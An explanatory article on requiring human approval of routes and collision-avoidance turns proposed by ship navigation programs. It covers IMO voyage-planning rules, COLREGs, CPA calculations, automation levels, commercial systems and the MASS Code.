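# Human Approval of Program-Proposed Routes in Ship Navigation

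## How a ship's route is decided, and where an approval step fits

Some ships carry programs that work out where the ship should go. A weather-routing program plans a voyage of days or weeks around the forecast. A collision avoidance system predicts conflicts with other ships and computes a turn or a change of speed to resolve them. The ship's owner can add an approval gate, a step in which a person must accept the program's route before the ship follows it. The program's route is called a route proposal, whether it covers an ocean crossing or a single turn, and the person who accepts or rejects it is called the approver.

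An approval step has to fit into the way seafarers already divide decisions about a ship's route. The master, the ship's captain, holds overall responsibility and approves the voyage plan. The officer of the watch, who is in charge of navigation on the bridge for a given period, follows that plan and changes course when other ships get in the way. A program can draft either the voyage plan or a course change, but the person approving the draft has much less time to review a course change.

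### The passage plan

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that makes the rules for international shipping, publishes the standard text on planning a voyage, *Guidelines for Voyage Planning* (resolution A.893(21), 2000). The guidelines divide the work into four stages: appraisal (gathering everything relevant to the voyage), detailed planning, execution, and monitoring the ship's progress against the plan.

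The plan runs from berth to berth, including the stretches where a local pilot will be aboard. It covers safe speeds, the minimum depth of water under the keel in shallow places, and turning points that allow for the ship's turning circle and the tide. It also covers how and how often the officers will fix the ship's position, and where the ship can go if an emergency forces it to abandon the plan. IMO's guidelines recommend that the master approve both the plan and its details before the voyage begins. The binding duty is in regulation V/34 of SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea. Maritime Mutual's *Voyage Planning ‘Best Practice’* quotes the regulation, which requires the master to ensure before going to sea that there is a plan for the voyage and that it takes IMO's guidelines into account.

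A navigational officer typically produces the route plan and the master verifies it, according to *Interaction of Harsh Weather Operation and Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Navigation* (Burmeister, Bruhn and Walther, 2015). So ships had a drafter and an approver long before any program drafted a route. The master has the same formal role whether the route comes from a junior officer or a program. But the officer has gone over the charts leg by leg and can answer questions about them, which the master cannot assume of a program.

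Burmeister and his co-authors had reason to be wary after examining four leading weather-routing programs, which computed routes for fuel, time and safety from forecasts reaching up to ten days ahead. All four were stand-alone applications with no link to the ship's cargo computer or sensors. Not all of them took account of traffic regulations or geographic constraints, and an officer could not always load the result directly into the ship's electronic chart. The products may well have improved in the eleven years since. But even a good list of waypoints covers only the first item in IMO's list of what a plan contains, and the master approves the whole plan.

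Routes may also come from shore. In June 2026, an IMO sub-committee finished draft guidance on exchanging route plans digitally between ships and shore services, according to the *NCSR 13 Brief* (2026) from ABS, a classification society that sets technical standards for ships and inspects them. The exchange would be voluntary, and the draft goes to IMO's Maritime Safety Committee for approval in December 2026.

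After the master signs the plan, the officer of the watch must still verify each course before using it, under IMO's watchkeeping code, which is reprinted in the Australian Maritime Safety Authority's *Watchkeeping Standards* (2013). If the ship has to depart substantially from the planned route, someone must plan an amended route first. The code does not specify who approves the amendment. Under IMO's guidelines, however, any change to the plan should be consistent with those guidelines, which on a natural reading means that the master should approve it.

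### Altering course for traffic

A plan made in port cannot include the other ships a vessel will meet on the way. The officer of the watch deals with these as the master's representative, and has primary responsibility at all times for safe navigation and for compliance with the COLREGs, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea. Under the watchkeeping code, the officer "shall not hesitate to use the helm, engines and sound signalling apparatus" in cases of need. An officer worried about the movements of other ships must call the master at once, but must also act without waiting if safety requires it.

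Four instruments matter here. Radar measures the distance and bearing of other ships from their echoes, and its tracking function derives their course and speed. The automatic identification system (AIS) broadcasts a ship's identity, position, course and speed by radio. ECDIS is the electronic chart display on which officers plan, check and follow the route. Track control steers the ship along the planned track, making the turns and correcting for drift, whereas a plain autopilot only holds a heading. Track control does not account for traffic, so it will follow the planned track into a collision unless a person or program changes the track.

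The COLREGs determine which ship must give way. When two power-driven ships in sight of each other are crossing with a risk of collision, the give-way ship is the one that has the other on its starboard (right-hand) side. Rule 15, as reproduced in Maritime SA's *Rule 11*, requires it to keep out of the way and, if circumstances allow, avoid crossing ahead of the other ship. Rule 16 requires it to act early and substantially. The other ship, called the stand-on ship, keeps its course and speed, but under Rule 17, as summarised in IMO's *Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, 1972 (COLREGs)*, it may also manoeuvre to avoid a collision itself.

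### Measuring the risk: a crossing encounter

Officers and programs assess an encounter largely by its CPA and TCPA. CPA, the closest point of approach, is the smallest distance at which two ships will pass if neither changes course or speed. TCPA is the time until the ships are that close.

Both come from treating own ship as fixed and watching the other move past. A ship on course C at speed S moves east at S·sin C and north at S·cos C. Let x and y be the other ship's position east and north of own ship, and let u and v be the other ship's eastward and northward speed minus own ship's. After a time t the squared distance between them is (x + ut)² + (y + vt)². Setting the derivative of that expression to zero gives the time at which the distance is smallest:

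TCPA = −(xu + yv) / (u² + v²)

Putting this time back into the distance gives:

CPA = |xv − yu| / √(u² + v²)

A negative TCPA means the closest approach has already passed. If both ships have the same course and speed, the denominator is zero and the distance between them never changes.

The worked examples in later sections use the following fictitious encounter. Own ship steers 000° (due north) at 15 knots (nautical miles per hour). The other ship is 6.5 nautical miles east and 6 nautical miles north of own ship, and steers 270° (due west), also at 15 knots. Both are power-driven, the weather is clear and each can see the other.

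Here x = 6.5 and y = 6. The other ship moves west at 15 knots and own ship moves north at 15, so u = −15 and v = −15. Then:

TCPA = (6.5 × 15 + 6 × 15) / (15² + 15²) = 187.5 / 450 = 0.417 hours, or 25 minutes

CPA = |−97.5 + 90| / √450 = 7.5 / 21.2 = 0.35 miles, or about 650 metres

The other ship bears 047°, on own ship's starboard bow, so own ship must give way.

| Minute | Other ship's position from own ship (miles) | Distance (miles) | Bearing |
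|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.50 east, 6.00 north | 8.85 | 047° |
| 10 | 4.00 east, 3.50 north | 5.32 | 049° |
| 20 | 1.50 east, 1.00 north | 1.80 | 056° |
| 24 | 0.50 east, level | 0.50 | 090° |
| 25 | 0.25 east, 0.25 south | 0.35 | 135° |
| 26 | dead astern | 0.50 | 180° |

In the first ten minutes the distance falls by three and a half miles while the bearing shifts by less than two degrees. A nearly steady bearing with a shrinking distance is the classic sign of collision risk, and an officer can detect it with just a compass. The row for minute 24 shows own ship crossing the other's bow, half a mile ahead of her, which the CPA alone doesn't show. If own ship does nothing, she passes uncomfortably close, on the side she should avoid under Rule 15.

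CPA and TCPA are forecasts, and this one assumes that the other ship will hold its course and speed. That is reasonable because the COLREGs require it to do so at first, but the forecast will be wrong if the stand-on ship's crew loses patience and turns. The calculation also can't determine whether 0.35 miles is too close. Are Jørgensen of DNV, the Norwegian classification society, points out in the society's *SAFEMATE showing the way for autonomous shipping* that many of the COLREGs are qualitative and need interpretation, while an algorithm needs definite limits. Somebody has to choose the distance at which the program treats an encounter as a conflict.

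### The approval gate

An approval gate is a step at which a person must approve the program's proposed route before it is carried out, and no response is treated as a refusal. With a veto window, the program acts on its proposal after a set period unless a person has stopped it.

Approving a route at a gate also differs from taking advice. In DNV's SAFEMATE project, a prototype built by the manufacturer Kongsberg Maritime ran on the ferry *Bastø VI*, which crosses the Oslofjord between Moss and Horten. The prototype detected objects around the ship with cameras, radar and AIS, computed a route around them and showed it to the navigator. Kongsberg then compared the logged data with what the navigator had done, which makes sense only if the navigator was still handling the ship independently. An officer who takes such advice must still turn the ship, but at a gate linked to the steering the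 officer only has to press a button, which takes the same effort whether the route is good or bad.

By contrast, the European research project MUNIN, for which Burmeister and his colleagues designed a navigation system, required no human approval for avoidance manoeuvres. In deep water, its unmanned bulk carrier would carry out its decisions first and inform people ashore afterwards, so that losing the satellite link during an encounter with another ship would not leave it unable to act.

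Where an approval step exists, voyage routes and avoidance manoeuvres differ in how long the reviewer has and in what the ship does in the meantime. A master can review a voyage route over hours, with charts and forecasts open, and send it back for changes. Until the master approves it, the ship stays in port or follows the old plan, which is usually safe. An officer has minutes to review an avoidance manoeuvre, and the ship keeps heading towards the conflict that prompted the proposal until the officer approves it. In the crossing encounter, if the officer doesn't approve the manoeuvre, the ship crosses half a mile ahead of another ship and then passes about 650 metres from her. The two kinds of approval should therefore have separate screens and procedures.

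The two kinds of proposal can also conflict. A turn that clears the traffic may put a ship beam-on to heavy seas. In the MUNIN design, weather limits constrain the avoidance manoeuvre unless the other ship poses an immediate danger, in which case avoidance takes priority. An approver needs to know whether the program has checked for such conflicts.

### One cycle, from detection to monitoring

*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) describes how human navigators apply the COLREGs: they assess the situation, decide which rule applies and then act. With an approval step, the program assesses and decides, the approver checks the decision, and the ship acts only after that. The full cycle has six steps: detect, propose, review, approve or reject, execute, and monitor.

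In the crossing encounter, the collision avoidance system detects the other ship at minute 0, computes a CPA of 0.35 miles and flags a conflict. It proposes that own ship turn 30° to starboard at minute 5 and hold her speed. Recalculating from the positions at minute 5, and ignoring the time the turn takes, gives a new CPA of 1.5 miles about 16 minutes later. Own ship passes behind the other, which satisfies Rule 15.

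The officer of the watch now reviews the proposal. A proper review means looking for anything that could make it wrong, such as a fishing boat that the radar missed, shallow water to starboard, or a conflict that the turn would create with a third ship. If the officer finds nothing wrong and approves, the program can execute the manoeuvre by changing the list of waypoints that track control follows. MUNIN's system worked this way in ordinary conditions but bypassed track control in close encounters to save time. If the officer rejects the proposal, own ship is still heading 000° at 15 knots and still has to give way, so the officer must also decide on another manoeuvre.

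The approval step restricts only the program. The officer must still use the helm when needed, even while a proposal is on the screen, so an interface that locked the steering until the officer responded would put the officer in breach of the watchkeeping code. That code is written for ships where an officer stays on the bridge. DNV's *IMO MSC 111* reports that IMO has adopted a separate MASS Code for ships that operate partly or wholly without one.

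Monitoring starts as soon as the ship begins to turn. Under the Australian Maritime Safety Authority text, the officer checks that an avoiding action is having the desired effect, which here means that the CPA should rise from 0.35 miles towards 1.5. If it stops rising, perhaps because the other ship has also turned, the cycle begins again with less time left. The officer may not hand over the watch until the manoeuvre is complete, so the person who approved the turn also monitors it to the end. Own ship must then return to her planned track. If the original proposal included the return leg, the officer has already approved it; otherwise, the return is a new proposal and needs its own approval.

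## Choosing which route decisions must wait for approval

Designers can require human approval for some proposals and give the program more or less authority over others. A voyage route, for example, may call for a different arrangement from a sudden turn. The four main options differ in who carries out the manoeuvre and what the ship does if nobody responds.

### From advice to supervised action

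With an approval gate, the program steers the manoeuvre once the officer approves it, rather than giving advice and leaving the steering to the officer. Either way, if the officer is busy with something else during the crossing encounter, own ship holds her course and passes 0.35 miles from the other ship.

With a veto window, the program announces its 30° turn to starboard at minute 0 and makes it at minute 5 unless the officer has stopped it. If the officer misses the announcement, the ship still turns and keeps the planned passing distance of 1.5 miles. But if the radar has missed a fishing boat to starboard, an officer who misses the announcement won't stop the ship from turning towards the boat. Under autonomous action with supervision, the program turns as soon as it calculates that a turn is needed and informs the officer, who can override it.

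A gate, which holds a proposed route until an officer approves it, guards against bad proposals. A veto window, which lets the route take effect unless an officer rejects it in time, guards against slow or absent officers. The choice between them depends largely on which of these problems is more likely and which would do more harm.

Under all of these options, the ship still needs someone who can handle it. Zhang and colleagues distinguish four operating scenarios. In one, the operator approves the system's proposal and the system carries it out. In the other three, the operator has rejected the proposal, the system has detected a danger but has no proposal, or only the operator has detected the danger. An approval screen does not help in these three scenarios, which all end in manual manoeuvring.

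### Levels of automation and class categories

Most classifications of automation draw on a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978 for remotely operated machines. Ørnulf Jan Rødseth of the Norwegian research institute SINTEF sets out its wording in Lee and Rødseth's *Proceedings of the 1st International Conference on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2018). At levels 2 to 4, the computer offers options, suggests one, or selects an action that the human can choose whether to carry out. At level 5, it selects an action "and implements it if human approves", which is an approval gate. At level 6, it informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it", which is a veto window. From level 7 up, the computer does the whole job, and the levels differ only in what it tells the human afterwards.

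Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023), in *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*, argue that the operator is still in control at level 6 because a person who can veto an action remains responsible for it. That may be a fair way to assign responsibility, but in practice, an officer who doesn't see the announcement of a turn has no influence on it at level 6, whereas at level 5 the ship would not turn until the officer approved.

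Classification societies have their own categories, which determine the technical requirements a ship must meet. DNV's *Ensuring the safety of autonomous shipping* describes the society's AROS notations for autonomous and remotely operated ships, in force since January 2025. The four categories are remote control, decision support, supervised autonomy and full autonomy. A decision support system gives advice that the operator can follow or reject. Under supervised autonomy, the system acts without waiting for acknowledgement, but the operator sees its planned actions in real time and can stop it.

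A gate waits for acknowledgement, so it belongs under decision support, together with systems that cannot move the rudder at all. DNV's *Autonomous and remotely operated ships* (2021), guideline CG-0264, has a separate category for functions that the system executes only after a person acknowledges them. A designer who wants a gate should state that requirement explicitly, because "decision support" doesn't specify who carries out the manoeuvre.

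In its advisory on autonomous functionality, ABS divides a task into monitoring, analysis, decision and action. A "smart" system monitors and analyzes, leaving decision and action to people. In a semi-autonomous system, people and machines share the decision and action, and in an autonomous system the machine performs all four steps under human supervision. At an approval gate, the human decides and the machine acts, so the function is semi-autonomous. ABS's *Requirements for Autonomous and Remote Control Functions* (2024) reserves "autonomous" for functions in which machines perform all four steps without needing human intervention.

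| Option | If nobody responds | Sheridan and Verplank level | AROS category | ABS level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Ship keeps her course | 2–4 | Decision support | Smart |
| Approval gate | Ship keeps her course | 5 | Decision support | Semi-autonomous |
| Veto window | Program carries out the manoeuvre | 6 | Supervised autonomy | Autonomous |
| Autonomous action with supervision | Manoeuvre continues | 7 | Supervised autonomy | Autonomous |

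The societies do not use the terms "approval gate" and "veto window", so those two rows are inferred from the societies' definitions. Both AROS and ABS put a five-minute veto window in the same category as a program that turns the ship and reports the turn as it happens, so the designer has to specify the length of the warning separately.

*NI641 Guidelines for autonomous shipping* (2019), from the French classification society Bureau Veritas, covers systems that decide and act with or without human supervision. The society's *Different Degrees of Automation* (2024) defines the degree of automation as "the degree of decision making (authority) deferred by the human to the system" and rates the degree of control separately. The definition is useful because it concerns authority, and a program may compute every route on a ship without having the authority to follow any of them.

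Øie, Norstein and colleagues (2020) recommend setting automation for each task and function rather than assigning a single level to a whole ship, which all such scales make tempting. For routes, that means asking whether each kind of decision should wait for a person. DNV GL (now DNV) carried out their study, *Study of the risks and regulatory issues of specific cases of MASS*, for the European Maritime Safety Agency.

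### Criteria for choosing

A gate costs something every time the program makes a proposal, and it helps only when the proposal is bad and the approver notices. Let p be the share of proposals that are bad and s the sensitivity of the review, meaning the share of bad proposals that the approver stops. Let W be the average harm that stopping a bad proposal avoids. Let A be the average cost of asking, which includes the delay, the approver's time and the good proposals that the approver wrongly rejects. Compared with letting the program act at once, a gate is worth having if:

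p × s × W > A

If one proposal in 50 is bad and the officer stops half of the bad ones, p × s is 0.01. Requiring approval is then worthwhile only if a bad manoeuvre does more than 100 times as much harm as asking does on average. Nobody has reliable values for all these quantities, but the formula shows how the criteria for choosing affect one another.

The time available affects both sides. A hurried officer checks less, which lowers s, while delay raises A. In the crossing encounter, each minute of waiting reduces the passing distance (CPA) by about 170 metres. The CPA is 1.5 miles if own ship makes the 30° turn at minute 5, 1.0 mile at minute 10, and 0.6 miles at minute 15.

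A wrong manoeuvre does less harm if the officer can reverse it. A mistaken turn in open water wastes a few minutes and some fuel if the officer notices it and turns back. The same turn beside a shoal can put the ship aground before anyone notices. Reversibility also affects whether the program should wait for approval or proceed unless the officer vetoes the manoeuvre within a set time, because an officer who misses the veto window can still correct a reversible manoeuvre.

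Sensitivity also depends on whether the approver knows anything that the program doesn't. An officer may have seen a small boat through the window or agreed by radio to pass another ship on an unusual side. A master knows how the cargo is stowed, and the weather-routing programs that Burmeister and his co-authors examined had no link to the cargo computer. If the approver sees only the program's display, the review can catch an unreasonable route but not a target missing from the display. The designer should be able to name what the approver will contribute before requiring approval.

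Finally, frequent proposals make each review less careful. If a program proposed a route every three minutes, the officer would have to review 80 during a four-hour watch. If nearly all of them were good, the officer would have little reason to keep looking closely, and s would fall towards zero, but the delay would remain.

There is also an argument against gates in general. In his paper in Lee and Rødseth, Rødseth points out that as automation takes over perceiving and analysing, people become involved only at the end of the process. This may distance operators from the physical situation and leave them unprepared when it changes quickly. An officer can approve a turn without looking at the traffic, which they would have to do to work out the turn themselves. Rødseth suggests that people supervise at a higher level and that the program call them when needed, though he adds that neither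 he nor his team had studied whether this helps.

### Four decisions compared

The table applies the criteria to a voyage route, an avoidance turn in open sea, a congested strait and an emergency turn. The times and frequencies are illustrative, and the first three columns apply when a qualified officer is on the bridge.

| | Voyage route | Open-sea avoidance turn | Congested strait | Last-minute emergency turn |
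|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Hours | Several minutes | A minute or two | Seconds |
| Cost of a wrong action | High: heavy weather or grounding | Moderate: a new conflict | High: collision or grounding | High, but so is the cost of doing nothing |
| Cost of delay | Usually low | Low at first, then rising | High | Extreme |
| Reversible? | Mostly, by replanning | Usually | Often not | No |
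| What the person may know | Cargo, crew, the ship's condition | Small craft, radio agreements | The same, plus advice from a pilot or traffic service | Perhaps a great deal, but with no time to explain it |
| Frequency | Once a voyage, plus amendments | A few a day | Every few minutes | Very rare |
| Suggested choice | Approval gate | Approval gate | Advice only | Autonomous action, with override |

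The voyage route is the easy case. The master has time, relevant knowledge and a duty to approve the plan anyway.

For the open-sea turn, a veto window is a serious alternative to a gate. A gate suits an officer who is awake and watching, because that officer can steer by hand if the program's proposal is late or bad. But if an officer doesn't answer for several minutes, the most likely explanation may be that the officer is asleep, ill or away from the screen, in which case holding course is the wrong response. A designer can combine the two with a gate that sounds an alarm and triggers a fallback when nobody answers. Experiments comparing how well people catch errors under approval and under veto also bear on this choice, and "How well people catch bad routes" covers them.

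In the strait, the officer would have to approve frequent proposals with little time for each, and errors could be serious. The traffic may also change while the officer is reading, so that the approved turn no longer suits the situation. It is better for the officer to steer while the program warns of conflicts and suggests ways to avoid them. According to Rødseth's paper, a ship that is almost fully autonomous in calm, deep water may likewise need direct human control in confined waters with heavy traffic. The officer could still approve a planned track through the strait beforehand, with as much time to review it as a voyage route allows.

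Any review of an emergency turn would use up the time needed to make it, so there is a case for letting the program act without approval. The case is stronger when the program has tracked the other ship steadily and proposed a turn that nobody answered than when it suddenly finds a ship half a mile ahead. A program that works well resolves most conflicts early, so a sudden detection at that range may mean that its sensors had missed the ship, and its information about everything else may be wrong as well. The designer could therefore limit emergency action to well-tracked targets and clear water, and make sure that the program never works against an officer who has already put the helm over.

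With these choices, the ship switches between arrangements during a voyage, which creates a risk of mode confusion. Øie and colleagues warn of this problem, in which the crew believe that the system is in a different mode from its actual one. An officer who thinks there is a gate when the program is running a veto window will expect the ship not to turn without a response, but it will turn anyway. The system should always show which arrangement is active, and the program shouldn't gain authority without the officer's confirmation.

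### What existing systems do

Existing products and prototypes cover most of the range. Most public information about them comes from their makers, who describe how the systems are meant to work but seldom publish how often officers accept or reject a proposal.

The SAFEMATE prototype only gave advice. Its project manager, Grunde Løvoll, says in DNV's account that the partners chose a narrow scope to build trust in the product without taking big risks. Because the prototype only advised, Kongsberg could also check the program against manoeuvres that the navigator had chosen independently. When an officer must approve the program's route, the officer decides after seeing it, so agreement between them is weaker evidence that the route was good.

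Advice-only systems are also on the market. *Accurate Launches 'Wheelhouse Co-Navigator' to Test Autonomy from Bridge* (The Maritime Executive, 2026), a press release from Accurate Industrial Controls, describes the Indian company's radar-based system for workboats and yachts. The system warns of collision risks and advises on avoiding them, while the crew steer. The company claims that the advice complies with the COLREGs, and presents the product as a first step for owners who may want more autonomy later.

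A Japanese manoeuvring assistant comes closer to making route decisions wait for approval. The shipping company Kawasaki Kisen Kaisha developed it with its subsidiary Kawasaki Kinkai Kisen Kaisha and two equipment makers, Japan Radio and YDK Technologies. According to MarineLink's *ClassNK Grants AIP for Maneuvering Assist System* (2023), the system predicts a collision and suggests up to two avoidance routes, each returning the ship to her original course line within an hour. Track control then follows the selected route. The developers tested the system at sea on the large cargo ship *Hokuren Maru No. 2*.

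Offering two routes has an advantage over a single approval button because the officer has to compare them. But the officer can choose the better route without checking that either is safe, so the screen must make refusing both as easy as choosing one. Because each route includes the return leg, the officer also approves a turn that may be most of an hour away, in traffic that nobody can yet see.

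The Norwegian company Maritime Robotics makes route approval a setting. Its *Autonomous Navigation, redefined* describes an operator-guided mode, in which the system proposes a plan and the operator approves or modifies it before it takes effect, and a fully autonomous mode, in which the system chooses and changes the route without human intervention. Because operators can modify a plan, they can correct a mostly good route instead of accepting its flaws or starting again. The program must then recheck the altered route, because the correction could introduce a conflict that would otherwise go undetected.

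The Japanese shipping company NYK designed its Action Planning and Execution System (APExS) around crew approval. According to NYK (2020), the computer analyses risks, supports the crew's decisions and carries out manoeuvres "under the crew's approval". ClassNK, the Japanese classification society, granted the framework approval in principle in February 2020. Approval in principle covers the concept design, so it is not evidence that crews reject bad manoeuvres at sea.

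A later version, APExS-auto, also automates approval. Seatrade Maritime's *Fully autonomous ship framework gets ClassNK AiP* lists approval among the automated processes, along with information gathering, analysis, planning and execution. A consortium adopted the framework for trials on a container ship that simulated a 790-kilometre voyage through busy shipping lanes. MarineLink's *ABS Approves Framework for Autonomous Navigation Lifecycle Management* (2025) reports that ABS gave APExS-auto its own approval in principle in March 2025. An automated approval step can still catch errors if it uses independent sensors or calculations, but it doesn't add what an officer might know.

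NYK justifies its system partly with the common claim that human error causes about 80% of marine accidents. In DNV's account of AROS, Are Jørgensen points out that this figure leaves out the accidents people prevent, and Rødseth's paper notes that nobody knows how many accidents crews avert on today's ships. The figure therefore cannot show whether taking an officer out of a decision would make that decision safer.

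### Leaving the bridge unattended in open ocean

A study that began in 2026 is examining whether the bridge could be left unattended for part of a voyage. The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* reports that the Korean navigation company Avikus is working with its parent HD Hyundai, the shipowner Polaris Shipping and ABS. Their test case is a 325,000-deadweight-tonne ore carrier, which spends much of its time in open ocean with little traffic. Avikus expects an unattended bridge to be the first form of autonomous shipping to reach the market under IMO's MASS Code, but it has a system to sell. The partners have announced no results.

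Requiring a person to approve each avoidance turn would defeat the purpose of leaving the bridge unattended. A person instead needs to decide whether conditions allow the bridge to be empty. Polaris plans to set the boundary between attended and unattended conditions using the ship's operating data, accounting for how quickly the crew can respond. ABS will assess the concept's safety and look for gaps in its compliance with the rules.

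Rødseth and Wennersberg's criterion for that boundary is that the program must be able to predict reliably that it won't need the crew, and to do so further ahead than their longest response time. They suggest 20 minutes as an example for a sleeping crew, and think this may be feasible in fair weather on the open sea with a good long-range radar.

The crossing encounter shows how demanding that is. Suppose the program cannot resolve the encounter and wakes an officer at minute 0, when the ships are 8.85 miles apart. An officer who needs 20 minutes to take over is ready at minute 20, when the ships are 1.8 miles apart, and a 30° turn then gives a CPA of only about 0.1 miles. For the officer to be ready at minute 5, the alarm would have to sound 15 minutes earlier, with the ships 14 miles apart. Radar may not detect small craft until they are much closer.

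The alarm also has to reach someone. Øie and colleagues studied three ship concepts with periodically unattended bridges, including an ocean-going bulk carrier. Industry experts at a two-day workshop identified the hazards that an officer might not hear the portable alarm, might be inside a tank, or might stay away because the system had always handled the situation before. The researchers had too little data to estimate how likely these hazards were. They recommended sounding the alarm earlier when the officer is further from the bridge, and alerting a second person if the first does not acknowledge it. If nobody responds in time, the ship should enter a fallback state, such as slowing down or holding position.

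## What maritime rules require of the person who approves

SOLAS and IMO's other treaties were written for ships run by people on board. Since 1 July 2026, IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* has supplemented them for ships that depend less on their crews. The Code is voluntary, so its provisions use "should", and each government decides whether to apply it. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), member states can test the Code while it is voluntary, before it becomes binding under SOLAS.

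The MASS Code is voluntary, but it can still affect how people judge a ship's owner or officers. In *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, Gustavo Leite Neves da Luz expects the Code's legal weight to depend largely on how national maritime administrations build it into their approvals and certificates. He suggests that this practice may shape what administrations and the industry regard as reasonable while IMO develops a binding version.

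Ships that follow the Code must still comply with SOLAS and the COLREGs, and have no privileges over conventional ships. In the crossing encounter, own ship must give way whether or not a proposed route is awaiting approval.

### Human oversight under paragraph 8.7

Paragraph 8.7 of IMO's Code covers the crew on board and remote operators, who run some or all of the ship's functions from elsewhere. Those responsible for managing the ship's operations should be able to:

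- understand and interpret the system's outputs;
- supervise the system and verify the decisions it initiates, "as appropriate";
- intervene or override the system if required.

In the crossing encounter, the program gives five minutes' notice of a 30° turn to starboard. To interpret the proposal, the officer of the watch has to remember that the predicted closest point of approach depends on the other ship holding her course and speed. To verify that the turn is safe, the officer needs information from outside the program, such as a compass bearing or a look at the water to starboard. To intervene, the officer has to steer by hand.

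The paragraph concerns what people are able to do but doesn't state when they must do it, and "as appropriate" leaves open which decisions need verifying.

People should also have "ample time and sufficient information" to build up situational awareness, take on responsibility and control the ship's functions, either directly or as supervisors. The Code defines situational awareness as perceiving the surroundings and the state of the ship's systems, comprehending what they mean and projecting what will happen next. An officer who has seen the other ship on the radar must therefore also recognise that their own ship has to give way, and foresee where both ships will be after the turn. The Code does not specify how long "ample time" is. The officer here has five minutes at most, and the section "Setting the time for review, and what happens without an answer" examines whether that is enough.

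Under the more demanding paragraph 8.7.2, the crew and remote operators should always be able and prepared to take over from autonomous functions "without risk to the outcome of the task". An unattended bridge could meet that standard only if the program reliably called someone early enough to take over safely.

A human master should be responsible for the ship in every mode of operation and have the means to intervene. Paragraph 14.2.1 makes this responsibility continuous, so the master remains responsible when the program proposes a turn and when the officer of the watch approves it.

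### Software that people can check and override

The Code's chapter on software calls for programs to be transparent and explainable in all their decision-making. Under paragraph 10.4, relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how it works, backed by auditable methods, data sources and design documents. Training and manuals could meet much of this. The paragraph doesn't specify what a screen should show beside each proposed turn, which "What to show the person who must decide" covers. On da Luz's reading, an explanation needn't reconstruct every computational step if it lets the person judge whether the output is reliable in the conditions the system was designed for.

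Paragraph 10.7, on controllability, relates more closely to the approver's task. The software should give operators accurate, timely and unambiguous information, and let them check the accuracy of its output and its performance at any time. Operators should be able to take control and adjust or override the system's behaviour quickly enough to minimise risk.

An approval screen with only "accept" and "reject" buttons may fall short of this. Rejecting a proposal stops one turn but doesn't let the officer adjust it or take control of the ship. IMO defines an override as taking over control of functions under autonomous or remote operation. Under paragraph 16.5, the means of override should be simple, work immediately and be independent of the system it controls. A "reject" button drawn by the program itself is not independent, because it may stop working when the program freezes. The ship needs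 a separate control, such as a switch that returns the steering to the officer.

### Which routes the master must approve

Under the Code, an autonomous navigation system should not be able to use a voyage plan, or any change to one, without the master's approval, "including verification of its correctness". If the system drafts the plan, it should present it in a form that lets the master approve it. Both provisions are "expected performances", IMO's term for detailed ways of meeting a broader requirement.

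The Code has no matching provision for avoidance manoeuvres. A person may approve each turn, but this approval is not required. Under the Code, the system should ensure that there is a means of acting in accordance with the COLREGs, in good time and based on a risk assessment, without creating another situation with intolerable risk. This difference is consistent with the argument for treating route approval and collision avoidance as separate decisions.

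The boundary between them can be unclear. In the crossing encounter, own ship turns 30° at 15 knots and is 2 miles off her planned track when she reaches her closest approach 16 minutes later. If the program makes the turn by changing the waypoints that track control follows, it has arguably modified the voyage plan, and the master would then have to approve what looked like the officer's decision. Under the Code, the system should stay within predefined limits of deviation and alert the master when circumstances call for a departure from the plan. A designer can reduce the problem by keeping temporary avoidance waypoints separate from the approved plan and having the master approve the deviation limits beforehand.

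The Code also does not explain whether a master can delegate approval to the officer of the watch. When IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the Code in May 2026, it considered the delegation of the master's tasks and agreed that delegation needed no separate provisions for now, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*. Until that changes, the written operating procedures in the ship's safety management system should state who may approve which proposals.

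### Whether an approval gate brings a ship under the Code

The Code applies to a ship if three conditions are met. The ship must be a cargo ship covered by chapter I of SOLAS, which broadly means one of at least 500 gross tonnage on international voyages. It must have systems that enable autonomous or remote operation. And the maritime administration of its flag state, the country where it is registered, must consider complying with other rules impracticable or insufficient. IMO invites governments to apply the Code to smaller ships as far as practicable, but not to passenger ships, so the Code wouldn't cover a ferry like *Bastø VI*.

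It is hard to tell whether a gate meets the second condition. Under the Code, equipment is autonomous if its makers designed and verified it to "determine control action(s) without human intervention" under specified conditions. A control action can be acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision or implementing an action. In the crossing encounter, the program acquires and analyses information by itself when it detects the other ship and works out a turn. On a literal reading, it is therefore autonomous even though an officer makes the decision.

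That reading is too broad, because an ordinary radar also tracks ships and calculates their closest point of approach by itself. The preamble rules out the most extreme result by stating that "enhanced automation does not qualify a ship as a MASS". But the same paragraph identifies a MASS by technology "augmenting or replacing" functions the crew would otherwise perform, and a program that works out avoidance turns augments the officer's work.

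On a narrower reading, to "determine" an action is to make the final decision on it, and at a gate the officer does that. The definition of a MASS supports this reading, because it describes a ship that can, to a varying degree, operate independently of human interaction, and a ship with a gate cannot alter course for traffic until somebody answers. But under the provisions on voyage plans, an autonomous navigation system is expected to wait for the master's approval, so waiting for a person can't be enough on its own to take a system outside the Code.

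The equipment's capabilities may matter as well as how the crew use it. The Maritime Robotics system can run with or without operator approval, so a ship fitted with it has equipment designed to act without human intervention, even if the owner never allows the autonomous mode.

The table shows the likely regulatory position of a SOLAS cargo ship under each arrangement. These answers are inferences from the definitions, and the flag administration still has to find the other rules impracticable or insufficient.

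| Arrangement | What happens without a person | Does the Code apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only, officer on the bridge | The program detects ships and suggests turns | Probably not |
| Approval gate, officer on the bridge | The program detects ships and works out turns, but cannot make them | Unclear |
| Veto window | The program also decides on the turn and makes it | Probably |
| Approval gate, approver ashore | The same as for a gate on the bridge, but a person operates the function from outside the ship | Probably, as remote operation |

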